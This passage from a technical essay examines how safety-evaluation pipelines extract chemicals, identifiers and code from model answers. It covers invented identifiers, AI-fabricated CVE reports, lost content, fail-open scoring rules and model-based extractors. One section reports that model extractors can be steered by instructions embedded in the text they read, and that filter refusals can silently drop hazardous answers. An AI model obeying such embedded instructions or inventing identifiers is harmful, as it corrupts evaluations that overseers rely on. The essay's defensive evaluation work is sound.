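Checking only whether an identifier exists would have missed at least 40% of ChatGPT-4o's wrong identifiers and around 60% of those from the two Llama models. For example, *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Rare Disease Concept Normalization* reports that an older version of ChatGPT gave HP:0012824 as the identifier for "Arterial dilation", when it belongs to the term "Severity".

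A language model working from memory is a poor choice for comparing the claim with the record. Saadi and Wang (2026), in *Same Molecule, Different Knowledge*, asked five open models for the gene symbols of human proteins. The models were right 0.0% of the time when given a UniProt accession, but four of the five were right 52% to 67% of the time when given the protein's full name. When the prompt paired an accession with the wrong gene symbol, these four models repeated the wrong symbol at least 85% of the time. In another test, models judged whether a SMILES string and a drug name referred to the same molecule, and they rejected only 17.5% to 43.1% of the wrong names that belonged to similar molecules. Leading models may do better, but ordinary software can retrieve the record and make the comparison directly.

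Software can also supply the right identifier when the name is clear. In *Structured Prompt Interrogation and Recursive Extraction of Semantics (SPIRES)*, GPT-3.5 alone gave the right Gene Ontology identifier for 3 of 100 terms. When a program looked up the terms in a database, 98 were right. *PEN-STACK* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes genome design tools that also look up identifiers and leave the field empty if the lookup fails. An extractor that is itself a language model needs this safeguard too, because it can invent identifiers.

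### When the registry itself is wrong

Even an identifier that passes all three tests can describe something that doesn't exist. In late July 2026, a new GitHub account published 55 security advisories, many of them about SQLite, a widely used database program. In *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, Berger (2026) reports that 54 were fabricated, probably with a language model. Several had already received CVE numbers, and the NVD rated some of them critical.

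Berger and other researchers at the security company JFrog compared the advisories with SQLite's source code. One advisory attributed the flaw to a function that the developers added years after the affected version. Another cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that is 2,706 lines long. The researchers also built the affected versions and ran the test inputs from six of the advisories, and none caused a crash.

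A fabricated flaw can receive a CVE number because nobody has to reproduce the flaw first. Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, explains that MITRE, which runs the CVE system, and most other organisations that assign numbers for other people's software trust the requester to have verified the report. According to The Next Web's *Someone posted 55 vulnerabilities in days. 54 were AI-invented*, reviewers at the NVD used to check records by hand but paused detailed analysis in early 2024, and the backlog passed 27,000 by the end of 2025. SQLite's lead developer, Hipp (2026), wrote in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* that MITRE had not contacted the project about the reports.

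MITRE appears to have rejected the whole batch on 31 July. A grader who looked up one of the numbers on 30 July could have found an entry describing a critical flaw, but a few days later would have found a rejected record. The extraction record should therefore include the lookup date and the entry's status. If the CVE number affects the grade, a reviewer can also check whether the software's developers list the flaw and whether the cited function exists in that version.

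Package registries can mislead a grader in a similar way. Of the 2,282 nonexistent package names that Churilov's models generated, people registered 25 within about six months, and at least one of the new packages contained malware. A lookup in November would have found packages that did not exist when the models generated their names in April. Churilov avoids this error by comparing the date of each package with the date of the answer.

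The dates don't help if someone registered the name before the model invented it. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half the names invented by small local models already existed on PyPI as low-quality placeholders or lookalikes. Churilov's rule would count these as real packages. To catch them, a checker has to look inside each package, for example to see whether it contains the functions the answer calls.

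### What an invented identifier should do to the grade

A grader might want to discard any answer that cites a nonexistent identifier. Identifiers are among the few details that software can check with near certainty, and an error in one may be a sign of errors elsewhere. This rule would have worked well for ChatGPT's advisories, because almost everything else in them was also wrong.

But the protein results suggest that a model may know a great deal about a protein under its usual name even if it cannot link a single accession to the right protein. A wrong accession or CAS number is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the answer. Similarly, in the SQLite case, one of the 55 advisories described a real bug, although the details in its CVE record were unverified. If MITRE's rejection also covered that advisory, a real flaw lost its record along with the fabricated ones.

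A better rule is to keep the answer and decide what to do with each identifier according to its purpose:

| Purpose | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| repeats a name | "aspirin (CAS 50-78-3)" | check aspirin; record the malformed number |
| conflicts with a name | "aspirin (CAS 64-17-5)" | check aspirin and ethanol; record the conflict |
| is the only reference | "dissolve 2 g of 50-78-3" | mark the item as unresolved |
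| makes code work | import of a package that doesn't exist | record that the code won't run as written; analyse the rest |
| is what the tester asked for | "What is aspirin's CAS number?" | mark the answer as wrong |

An invented package makes a program less useful, but the mistake may be easy to fix. All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names, and 54 of these differ by a single character from a registered package. A programmer who gets an error message might find the right name in seconds, so a grader shouldn't treat the code as worthless.

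Discarding every answer that contains an invented identifier can noticeably lower the measured hazard. Suppose 20 of an evaluation's 100 answers contain one. Of those 20, 8 correctly name a chemical on a control list, and 12 of the other 80 also name a listed chemical. Discarding the 20 answers lowers the share that name a listed chemical from 20% to 15%.

| Treatment of the 20 answers | Share of answers with a match |
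|---|---|
| kept, with the bad identifiers recorded | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| removed from the evaluation | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| counted as safe | 12 of 100 (12%) |

An evaluator who keeps answers with invented identifiers can still account for the errors. The evaluator can report the share of identifiers that are invented as a separate measure of reliability, and show the list to whoever judges how useful the answer is. This matters if the grade is supposed to measure practical help, because a beginner who can't tell which identifiers are real may waste days trying to use an invented one.

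That share reflects the prompt as well as the model. In a test by Ali and colleagues, three models without tools had to provide 240 technical quantities they could not compute, and they invented 97% to 100% of them. After a warning not to make anything up, two models invented none and the third invented five. A warning may affect invented identifiers differently, but an evaluator comparing two models should at least give both the same instructions about uncertain details.

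## How does content get lost between the answer and the tool?

An item can go missing at any stage between the model's output and the final verdict, often without an error message. Six mechanisms are common:

| Mechanism | In the answer | What reaches the tool |
|---|---|---|
| a length limit cuts the answer off | "Dissolve the aspirin in etha" | aspirin only |
| a search pattern does not match | `**Solvent:** ethanol`, when the pattern expects no asterisks | nothing |
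| a parser returns nothing | `CC(=O)Oc1cccccC(=O)O`, whose ring never closes | nothing, because the script skips the item |
| duplicate removal drops a mention | 5 mL of ethanol in step 1 and 50 mL in step 3 | ethanol, 5 mL |
| the output form has no place for the item | "ethanol and water, 1:1", when the form has one solvent field | ethanol |
| an empty list counts as clean | any item that one of the other mechanisms removed | nothing, and the verdict is "clean" |

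Some of the clearest measurements of cut-off answers and failed patterns come from mathematics benchmarks, where every problem has a known answer.

### Answers that stop too early

Testers set a limit on how many tokens, or word fragments, a model can write in one answer. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured what this limit does to a score. He gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 1,319 school arithmetic problems from the benchmark GSM8K. The model, the prompts and the extraction rule stayed the same, and only the limit changed:

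| Limit in tokens | Answers cut off | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0% | 0.08% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

Models that reason before they answer need a higher token limit. When Verma turned on the model's reasoning and set the limit at 256 tokens, the reasoning used all of them and the average length of the final answer was zero. A limit that worked for an older model may therefore leave no answer to extract from a newer one.

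A generous token limit adds little to the output, because most answers end before reaching it. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens increased the average length only from 290.4 to 293.3 tokens and changed seven of the 1,319 final answers. Verma recommends raising the limit until almost no answers reach it and reporting the share that do.

An incomplete procedure is harder to notice than an incomplete calculation. An arithmetic answer that stops early usually has no final number, but a procedure that stops after step 3 of 6 may already name several chemicals, and the tool will return normal verdicts on them. Most services for running models report why the model stopped, and the extractor should store that reason.

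If the extractor is a language model, its output can also reach a length limit. A JSON list that breaks off will not parse, which at least reveals the problem. But some programs repair such lists by closing the open brackets, which produces a shorter list that looks complete.

### Three extraction rules for the same answers

In another experiment, Verma generated one set of answers to the same problems, with a limit of 512 tokens, and scored it with three extraction rules:

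| Rule | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| take the last number in the answer | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| take the number after the marker `####` | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| look for a phrase such as "answer is" or an equals sign, otherwise take the last number | 720 | 54.59% |

The marker rule missed some answers where the final value came later in the text. The phrase rule did much worse because it sometimes took a number from the middle of the calculation. For example, a rule that looks for an equals sign could return 12 instead of 24 from "One box holds 4 × 3 = 12 pens, so two boxes hold 24". Because the phrase rule falls back on the last number, it nearly always returns something, so counting blank results would not have revealed the problem.

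*Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar error in a public script for scoring arithmetic problems in several languages. The script deletes commas and then removes any zeros at the end of a decimal. A French answer may write two thousand as "2.000", which the script turns into 2. Adapting the script to French number formats raised GPT-5's score on the French problems by about 10 percentage points, and correcting faulty translations added another 8.4. The gap between English and French shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2, so almost all of the model's apparent weakness in French came from measurement errors.

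These percentages describe arithmetic answers and can't be used to predict how many molecules or scripts an extractor would lose. The mechanism still carries over, because a length limit cuts off any kind of text and a pattern compares characters regardless of what they stand for. Extraction is probably harder from a chemistry answer, which may contain a dozen items with no marker for any of them.

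Losses are also easier to find in arithmetic, because checking against the answer key reveals a missing or wrong number. Without a key, somebody has to read the original text, which is how researchers found that Seek & Blastn had missed nearly 10% of the sequences in new papers.

### Empty results, merged items and missing fields

The script that Peter and colleagues examined looks for a fixed word, such as "Answer" in English, and returns an empty string if the word is missing. Nothing marks the empty string as an error for the next program. In a chemistry pipeline, RDKit would accept the empty string, the control-list matcher would find no match, and the report would list the item as clean.

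*Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) reports that some language model judges returned valid JSON that contained no information, which is harder to detect than output that fails to parse. Similarly, if an extractor returns `{"compounds": []}`, the answer may contain no compounds, or the extractor may not have listed them.

Removing duplicates saves time because the tool then checks each molecule only once. But a program that keeps only the first record for each structure will lose the 50 mL of ethanol in the table above. A program can also merge different substances if it compares only part of each identifier. The first 14 characters of an InChIKey encode how the atoms connect but leave out stereochemistry, so a program that compares only those characters would treat spearmint carvone and caraway carvone as one compound. The extractor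 can avoid both errors by sending each full structure to the tool once and keeping a separate record of every mention.

Content can also get lost when the extractor's form has no field for it. A form for chemicals may have no place for baker's yeast or a Python script, so the extractor has to drop the item or put it in the wrong field. A free-text field for anything that fits nowhere else would at least preserve the wording for a reviewer.

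### How a committee's rejection became an approval

A single line of Python can turn all these losses into a clean result:

```
clean = all(passes_check(item) for item in items)
```

Python's `all` function returns `True` for an empty list because no item in it fails. A tool that uses `all` to combine its checks will therefore pass an answer from which the extractor recovered nothing, just as it passes an answer that met every check. The programmer has created a fail-open rule, perhaps without intending to. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found fail-open handling in 30 of 40 popular open-source agent systems.

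Zhang and colleagues traced a case in chemistry while comparing ChemTriage with a committee of language models. The committee reviews plans for chemical syntheses before an automated laboratory runs them. Specialist models report on topics such as toxicity and equipment, and an arbiter model recommends approving the plan, referring it to a person or rejecting it. An ordinary program then makes the final decision.

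That program keeps a specialist's warning only if it can link the warning to a structured record, and discards the rest as ungrounded. For example, a warning about missing evidence has to cite the identifier of a laboratory resource that the system has already flagged as unresolved or conflicting. If no warnings are left, the program approves the plan.

Requiring a link is a reasonable defence against objections that a model has invented. But when the program cannot link a warning, it is a mistake to treat the warning as if nobody had raised it.

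In the case Zhang and colleagues examined, the plan was to run the reaction at a lower temperature and for half as long as in the published procedure, with less of each reagent. The arbiter recommended rejecting the plan and recorded two blocking problems, but the program approved it.

To find the cause, the researchers reran the program on the saved reports without calling any model. They changed only the arbiter's recommendation, trying "approve", "escalate" and "reject". The program approved the plan all three times, so the recommendation had no effect on this decision, and the error lay in the program's rule.

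Replaying a case takes little effort and would suit any extraction pipeline, although a single replay doesn't show how often the rule causes errors. A team could give its pipeline's final step a match, an unresolved item and an empty list, and check that the three verdicts differ.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of the committee in which the arbiter's decision to stop a plan always survives. They ran both versions on 12 plans, ten of which produced a result from each:

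| | Original rule | Rule that preserves stops |
|---|---|---|
| plans approved without sufficient support | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| sound plans held back | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The numbers are tiny, but as expected, the new rule let fewer unsupported plans through and sent more of the sound plans to people for review.

ChemTriage itself has a similar protection. It lists the plan's requirements and marks each as established, unresolved or contradicted. If the first model finds that an explicit success criterion is unresolved or contradicted, the review ends and no later stage can approve the plan. For other requirements, the program keeps the stricter of two models' findings, although a further check can set aside a concern that only the first model raised. ChemTriage rejects the plan if any remaining requirement is contradicted, refers it to a person if any is unresolved, and approves it only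 if neither applies. The program also checks that the list covers the requirements, which should prevent an empty list from passing.

### Which answers get lost

How much an extractor loses depends on the model, the task and the way the tester asks. Because the loss isn't random, an evaluator can't correct every model's result by the same factor.

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, asked 36 open models to end their answers with "Final answer:" and extracted whatever followed. They then calculated how much of each model's measured accuracy this step cost. In the Llama 3 family, the effect of model size reversed between two kinds of task:

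| Llama 3 model | Points lost when finding answers in a text | Points lost in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 1B (smallest) | 18.1 | 11.1 |
| 3B | 15.6 | 2.6 |
| 8B | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| 70B (largest) | 0.1 | 29.0 |

The largest model put over 60% of its mathematics answers in the wrong format, and extraction and matching errors together lowered its average rank by about 13 places. So the extraction rule most understated the performance of the weakest model in one task and of the strongest model in the other.

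Strong models can also have high failure rates. *AMEL* (2026) asked models for yes-or-no judgements and could not read 7.1% of 84,088 responses. The rate was 22.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model in early 2026, and 0.05% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

The prompt can affect how much content is lost as much as the model does. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), the original parser failed on 19.5% of answers when the prompt contained no worked examples and on 76% when it contained five. Without a better parser, Llama 3.3 70B would have ranked last, although it was the strongest model when prompts had no examples.

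Loss can also depend on what a study is measuring. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) disturbed the internal activity of language models and asked the models what they noticed. Stronger disturbances generally produced more unreadable reports, so discarding those reports removed more trials from the disturbed group than from the control group. A hazard evaluation could have the same problem if its most serious requests lead to the longest answers.

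Even a good parser tends to lose messy answers. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) checked 500 answers by hand and found that its parser failed on only 1.3%. These answers contradicted themselves, buried the result in thousands of tokens or repeated one character endlessly. The study treats them as failures of the model and leaves them out of its accuracy figures. That is defensible for arithmetic, but in a hazard evaluation a patient reader could still use information buried in a very long answer.

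An answer may be badly formatted because a weak model became incoherent, or long because a strong model covered more steps. Suppose two models each name a listed chemical in 20 of 100 answers. If the extractor finds 95% of these chemicals in one model's short answers and 60% in the other's long ones, it will report 19 matches for the first model and 12 for the second. The model with the more detailed answers would look considerably safer.

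Uneven loss does not always change the conclusion. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), the smallest of seven judges gave unreadable verdicts 23% of the time. The researchers had kept a record of these failures, so they could recalculate each judge's error rate with the unreadable verdicts counted as positive, as negative, or left out. The choice changed the rate by at most 6.1 percentage points, and by less than 2 for five of the seven judges.

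### Recording four outcomes instead of one

A report that gives only "match" or "no match" combines four situations that call for different responses:

| Outcome | Meaning | Example | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing present | the answer is complete and the extractor found no item | a one-sentence refusal | occasional spot checks |
| present but unresolved | the extractor noticed an item but could not convert it | "the usual stabiliser" | human review |
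| tool failure | the tool received an input but returned no verdict | the matcher timed out on `CCO` | run it again, then review |
| checked clean | the tool returned a verdict and found no match | `CCO` is not on the list | none |

One answer can contain items with different outcomes, so the extractor should record an outcome for each item. The whole answer should count as clean only if it is complete, it contains at least one item, and every item is clean. An answer that reached its length limit needs a rerun, even if everything before the cutoff was clean.

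Other software already separates such outcomes. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing models, distinguishes errors from samples that it could not score. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, if Inspect cannot extract a grade from a judge's output, it marks the sample as unscored, gives the reason and stores "not a number" as the score, which nobody can mistake for a zero. Broadcom's *Results Reported by the Scanner* describes a program that checks computers for compliance with security rules and reports "error", "not checked" and "unknown" separately from "pass" and "fail".

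Separate outcomes also let researchers report a result in more than one way. *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* (2026) lists two averages for models with many unreadable outputs. On one task, AffectGPT scored 4.64 with unreadable outputs counted as zero and 27.38 on the 17% of outputs that the parser could read, and either number alone would be misleading.

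The "nothing present" outcome is the weak point, because an extractor that misses an item will return this outcome with no sign of doubt. A simple second check can catch some of these errors. For example, if an answer contains "20 mL" or a code fence but the extractor found no chemical or code, the program can change the outcome to "unresolved". Estimating how many items both the extractor and the second check miss requires checking a sample by hand.

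Items the extractor can't resolve mainly create work for human reviewers. In an evaluation with 1,000 answers of five items each, a 5% failure rate leaves 250 items to review. At five minutes each, that takes about 21 hours. If the failures are independent, they affect about 226 answers, and reviewing those answers in full would take much longer than reviewing only the unresolved items. Reducing the failure rate to 2% would cut the work to about eight hours.

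Repeated failures take less work to fix than this estimate suggests. If the same unknown trade name appears in 40 answers, a reviewer can identify it once, add it to the dictionary and rerun the extractor. Tool failures often disappear on a second attempt. Vague references take the most work because a chemist has to read the whole answer to resolve them. If a team doesn't have time to review them all, it can mark the rest as unresolved and publish their number beside the number of clean items.

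## Should a language model do the extraction?

An extractor can search an answer with fixed rules, such as patterns and parsers, or ask a language model to list the items in it. Several research groups have compared the two methods on exam answers, court verdicts and medical notes. Their results suggest dividing the work between them, because models are good at finding an item but less reliable at writing it down exactly.

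### What rules do well

A rule always gives the same output for the same text, and a reviewer can see which rule produced it. This was useful in *SEPAL* (2026), a study of cooperating language models. Its extractor looks for a final-answer marker near the end of a response, then tries weaker patterns, and returns "invalid" if none match. During development, the researchers noticed that the rule for yes-or-no questions was too narrow for replies such as "A: Yes". They corrected it and rescored every affected answer from stored copies, without running the models again. Each results file records the parser version that produced it.

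A team that uses a hosted language model as its extractor can't count on getting the same result twice. Ali and colleagues point out that hosted models do not always return the same verdict for identical queries, even when the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, is fixed. The developer may also replace the model behind the service.

Rules are less likely than models to invent content, but a careless last step can still do so. In *ABCD* (2026), a study of bias in multiple-choice tests, the first pattern found the answer in over 95% of outputs for most models. If no pattern finds an answer, the program picks one at random. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) uses a longer series of patterns that ends in loose guesses. For arithmetic, the last resort is to take the final number in the text. For multiple choice, the program may accept the last A, B, C or D, which could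 be the word "A".

Laddha and colleagues' program returned an answer for 93.8% to 100% of responses, depending on the model and dataset. These percentages include wrong answers, so looser guessing would raise them. While a guess on an exam affects one mark, a guess in a hazard check could add a chemical that the answer never mentioned. The last rule should therefore return "unresolved" instead of guessing.

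### Patterns compared with a model judge

*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on a European language model, compares both methods with human judgement. The researchers took 100 questions from each of four benchmarks and collected answers from three models. The prompt told the models to finish with "the answer is X". Human annotators then marked all 1,200 answers as right or wrong. The researchers scored the same answers with search patterns from an earlier project, and with three judge models whose verdicts they averaged. These are the shares marked correct on two of the benchmarks:

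| Benchmark | Tested model | Patterns | Judges | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | Llama 3.3 70B | 57% | 92.3% | 92% |
| GSM8K | Qwen3 32B | 59% | 90% | 90% |
| GSM8K | Gemma 3 27B | 82% | 93% | 93% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 88.7% | 89% |
| MMLU | Qwen3 32B | 79% | 84% | 85% |
| MMLU | Gemma 3 27B | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Across all four benchmarks, the judges' verdicts correlated with the human verdicts at 0.967 or higher, while the correlation for the patterns ranged from 0.34 to 1. The patterns also ranked Gemma above Qwen3 on MMLU, although Gemma scored five points lower under the human annotations. Gemma had kept closely to the requested format, and on three of the four benchmarks the patterns agreed with the human annotations on all of its answers. The other models more often used bold type, boxes or other formatting that the patterns did not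 recognise.

This is strong evidence against using borrowed patterns, but weaker evidence for using a model as an extractor. The judges were given the question and the correct answer, so they only had to decide whether two answers matched. An extractor in a hazard evaluation has no answer key and has to find every item.

Patterns can also do much better when somebody adapts them to the material. For *Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025), which tests what models know about time zones, two annotators labelled 3,600 responses. The researchers developed their patterns on half of these and tested them on the other half, where they were at least 98% accurate for every model. A time such as "02:17 AM" has few possible forms, so the result probably carries over to CAS numbers, CVE numbers and fenced code, but not to phrases such as "the usual stabiliser".

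Medical notes are closer to the prose of a long answer. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) compares patterns and models on hospital discharge summaries. The patterns rarely raised false alarms but found fewer cases. They flagged acute kidney injury in 3.5% of notes, substantially fewer than either the models or the hospital's diagnosis codes did. The models and the codes also disagreed with each other. In a pooled sample of 6,500 notes, 150 had the code although none of three versions of the model extraction found the condition, and 103 had no code although all three found it. Hospital codes can be wrong too, so these counts don't show which source was right, but they show that agreement among several model runs doesn't guarantee that nothing is missing.

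### An audit of a model extractor

In *LogicSkills*, Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026) checked a model extractor directly. Their benchmark includes tasks such as translating English sentences into logical formulas. GPT-4o converts each raw answer into a standard form, which a theorem prover then tests. To check the extractions, they drew 100 answers and asked GPT-4o whether each extraction faithfully reflected the raw answer. GPT-4o flagged five, and a person then reviewed those five and ten of the other 95.

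The review found one clear error, in which the extractor missed the tested model's midway revision to part of its answer. In another case, GPT-4o correctly copied a malformed formula but failed to repair it. The other three answers contradicted themselves, and the reviewer considered the extractions reasonable. The researchers put the extractor's accuracy at 98% to 99%.

That estimate depends on GPT-4o flagging its own mistakes, because nobody checked the other 85 extractions by hand. If the ten unflagged cases contained no errors, as the result implies, the true error rate among unflagged cases could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The rate is probably much lower. A person could have read all 100 cases in a few hours and produced a far better estimate.

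We should expect the clear error in hazard evaluations too. A model may write "dissolve it in ethanol" and correct this to water three paragraphs later. An extractor that keeps only the ethanol version gets the final procedure wrong, and one that keeps only the water version omits an instruction the reader has seen.

### Using a model only when the rules fail

A cascade runs the rules first and calls a model only if they return nothing. In *What Are the Facts?*, Bendová, Knap and colleagues (2025) tested this by extracting the passage describing what the offender did from Slovak criminal verdicts. Slovak courts mark new parts of a verdict by spacing out the letters of certain words, L I K E T H I S, and the rules can search for these words. Law students marked the right passage in 400 verdicts.

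| Method | Found a passage | Matched the students' passage at 95% or better |
|---|---|---|
| simple patterns | 40.5% | 34.5% |
| patterns adapted to spacing and other variations | 97.0% | 89.5% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 98.75% | 91.75% |
| adapted patterns, then Gemini if they found nothing | 99.5% | 92.0% |

Better patterns closed most of the gap between the simple rules and the model. The model also relied partly on the rules, because a general description of the passage worked poorly as a prompt. Gemini's results became reliable only after the researchers listed the phrases that typically begin and end the passage.

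The adapted patterns found nothing in 12 verdicts, and Gemini found a passage in ten of them. The totals imply that all ten were close matches. The patterns also returned 30 passages that did not match closely, but the cascade left these unchanged because it calls Gemini only when the patterns find nothing.

The cascade's weakness is clearer when only exact matches count. By that measure, Gemini alone scored 91.8%, the adapted patterns 9.0% and the cascade 11.5%. The patterns presumably picked up stray characters at the edges of a passage, which do little harm in a court verdict but could ruin a SMILES string.

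*Noise or Nuance* (2025) got worse results when it used a language model for extraction than when it used patterns alone. It filled a knowledge base from language models' responses and compared three ways of extracting facts from them. Patterns alone had an F1 score of 0.283, patterns with a model as fallback 0.152, and the model alone 0.133. The fallback raised recall only from 0.300 to 0.310 but lowered precision from 0.268 to 0.101. The researchers suspect that responses in which the patterns found nothing were often poor answers, so leaving them out had helped.

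Their score measures whether the extracted facts are true, so it penalises an extractor for copying a false statement. A hazard evaluation needs a record of what the answer says, including its mistakes. The result is still a reason to test a fallback model on texts the rules could not handle. The model receives only those texts, and its accuracy on ordinary answers may be much higher.

The fallback model's prompt also needs to allow an empty result. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) uses a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, when its patterns fail. The prompt for mathematics problems lets the model report that there is no answer, but the prompt for multiple-choice questions requires a letter from A to J, so the model has to name one even if the response stopped before choosing. An extractor for chemicals with a similar prompt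 would have to name a chemical for every answer.

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reverses the order. Its pipeline runs both methods on every multiple-choice response, uses GPT-4o-mini's result if there is one, and otherwise uses the patterns' result. Whichever result a team prefers, running both methods lets it compare the two lists and investigate the differences. A rules-first cascade can't reveal these differences, because the model runs only on answers for which the rules returned nothing. Cost is rarely a reason to avoid the second run; Bendová and colleagues paid about 49 cents per 1,000 verdicts.

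### When the extractor corrects the answer

Suppose a tester asks which compound forms first when ethanol oxidises. The right answer is ethanal, also called acetaldehyde, but the tested model writes "ethanl". No compound has that name, and it is one letter short of both ethanal and ethanol, which is a wrong answer.

| Correction | SMILES | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| "ethanl" to "ethanal" | `CC=O` | correct |
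| "ethanl" to "ethanol" | `CCO` | wrong |
| none | none | unresolved, with both candidates recorded |

A language model used as the extractor probably has enough chemistry knowledge to correct a misspelled name, and it may have been exposed to the question. If it corrects a misspelling to "ethanal", the checking tool receives a valid structure, and the tested model gets credit for an answer that the extractor supplied. The final record does not show the misspelling.

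Some corrections are fair. In "dissolve the aspirin in 20 mL of ethanl", nearly every chemist would read "ethanol", and a grade that ignored the solvent would understate how useful the answer is. The extractor can suggest that reading if it labels the correction as inferred, just as it would label a solvent that the answer did not name.

The same problem arises in Rabern and colleagues' benchmark. The extractor may change `&` to the standard symbol for "and", which is harmless because the formula keeps its meaning. But about half of the 1,803 wrong formulas had structural faults, such as unmatched brackets, and an extractor that repaired those would raise the score for the skill the task measures. The boundary between normalising a formula and repairing it can be unclear. In the audit's second case, the reviewer described leaving a malformed formula alone as a failure to normalise it.

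The more an extractor has to write, the more chances it has to correct or damage the content. If the answer gives only a name, asking for a SMILES string adds a conversion, which GPT-5 got right less than half the time in the test described earlier.

### Refusals and instructions inside the text

A model extractor may refuse to process some text. Gemini failed on five of the 400 Slovak verdicts (1.25%) because they exceeded the token limit or triggered the provider's content filter. Bendová and colleagues think the filter probably reacted to subjects such as narcotics. If filters react to hazardous subjects, a dangerous-capability evaluation could lose a far larger share of its answers.

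The loss can also be uneven. In the test of protein sequences by Ali and colleagues, described earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 gave no verdict on most of the stand-ins for toxins but gave one on 82 of the 100 harmless sequences. An extractor may refuse less often, because it copies sequences rather than judging them. But if its refusals followed a similar pattern, it would lose the most content from the most hazardous answers, and a program that treated a refusal as an empty list would report those answers as clean.

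If the model refuses to extract claims, the extractor should record a tool failure and send the answer to a person or another model. A model that runs on the team's own computers avoids a provider's filter and keeps confidential answers inside the laboratory, but it may still refuse.

A model extractor may also follow instructions in the text it is supposed to process. Ali and colleagues found that text in the input could change the verdicts of the two open models they tested for this problem. The verdicts of BioFirewall, their rule-based screen for genome-editing plans, did not change, because the screen is designed to discard free text before producing a verdict.

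That protection begins only after somebody has put the plan into structured fields, and the researchers do not try to defend that step. In an evaluation pipeline, the extractor fills in the fields and has to read all the text that the screen ignores. Connecting a model extractor to a rule-based checking tool therefore does not make the whole pipeline resistant to instructions in the answer. A separate rule-based search gives some protection, because pattern matching does not carry out instructions in the text.

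### Let the model mark and a program copy

The mixed design uses the model to find items but never to write them. Take the sentence "Dissolve 2 g of 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid in ethyl acetate":

1. A program numbers the words and gives the numbered text to the model:

   ```
   [1]Dissolve [2]2 [3]g [4]of [5]2-acetyloxybenzoic
   [6]acid [7]in [8]ethyl [9]acetate
   ```

2. The model returns numbers and labels: words 5–6 are a chemical, the solute, with its amount in words 2–3, and words 8–9 are a chemical, the solvent.
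3. The program copies the exact characters of those words from the stored answer.
4. A parser validates each item according to its type. OPSIN converts the two names here, RDKit would read a SMILES string, and a short script would check the letters of a DNA sequence.
5. A rule-based extractor searches the same text separately. If the two lists differ, or a parser rejects an item, a person decides.

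For code, the program can number lines instead of words. Patterns alone can find items with a fixed form, such as CAS numbers and long runs of DNA letters, so the model is less necessary for these. Ali and colleagues use patterns to search partial replies for DNA strings, genome coordinates and protocol steps, and any match sends the reply to full review.

This design prevents several errors described above. The model can't drop a letter from a sequence, add a chemical that isn't in the text, or silently correct a name, because every character comes from the stored answer. For example, the misspelling "ethanl" would reach OPSIN as written, and OPSIN should reject it.

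Bendová and colleagues tested a close relative of this design. Gemini writes out the passage, and a program then finds the most similar passage in the original verdict and stores that instead. A comparison of 100 of Gemini's raw outputs with the original text shows why this step is needed:

| Similarity to the original passage | Outputs |
|---|---|
| identical | 26 |
| 95–99% | 71 |
| 90–94% | 2 |
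| 80–89% | 1 |

Outputs averaged 1,257 characters, so even 99% similarity means about a dozen differences. A reader of a court verdict might not notice them, but a dozen changed letters in a DNA sequence could make a database search fail. Once the program has replaced the output, the stored passage is an exact excerpt. If Gemini had invented a passage, the program would find nothing similar enough and could report the failure.

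Matching by similarity works for long passages but is risky for short names. "Methanol" and "ethanol" differ by one letter out of eight, so a program that accepted anything above 85% similarity could replace one with the other. Short items therefore need word numbers or an exact match.

### Errors that marking does not prevent

The model can still miss an item. Bendová and colleagues also tried Gemini on 200 difficult verdicts, and it found no passage in 24 of them. In nearly all of these, the wording did not fit the formats in the prompt, so the model reported no match, as instructed. A model with narrow instructions can therefore miss unexpected phrasing much as a rule does.

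The separate rule-based search catches some of the items the model misses. If the model missed 5% of items and the rules missed 20%, and the misses were independent, both would miss 1%. But the same vague or unusual wording is likely to make both miss an item, so the share would be higher.

The model can also mark the wrong words. If it marked only word 9 in the example, the program would copy "acetate", and OPSIN would accept it as the name of an ion. The second search should expose this error if its rules look for the longest name that OPSIN can read. Some names are also split by other words, as methyl acetate is in "methyl or ethyl acetate", so the model has to mark two pieces and the program has to record that it joined them.

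Exact copying does not prevent binding errors. The model may mark "2 g" and both chemicals correctly but wrongly attach the amount to the solvent. Because the amount is also marked, a reviewer can at least confirm that it appears in the answer and see how far it is from the chemical. Seek & Blastn copied most sequences correctly but often failed to link them to the right claim, which suggests that binding may account for most of the remaining errors.

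The person who settles disagreements can also be wrong. The pairs of law students agreed on 97% of the ordinary verdicts and 95.5% of the difficult ones. For *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), two people answered four yes-or-no questions about research papers, and their answers matched for 80% to 92% of the papers, depending on the question. A second reviewer is therefore worthwhile for any item that would change the grade.

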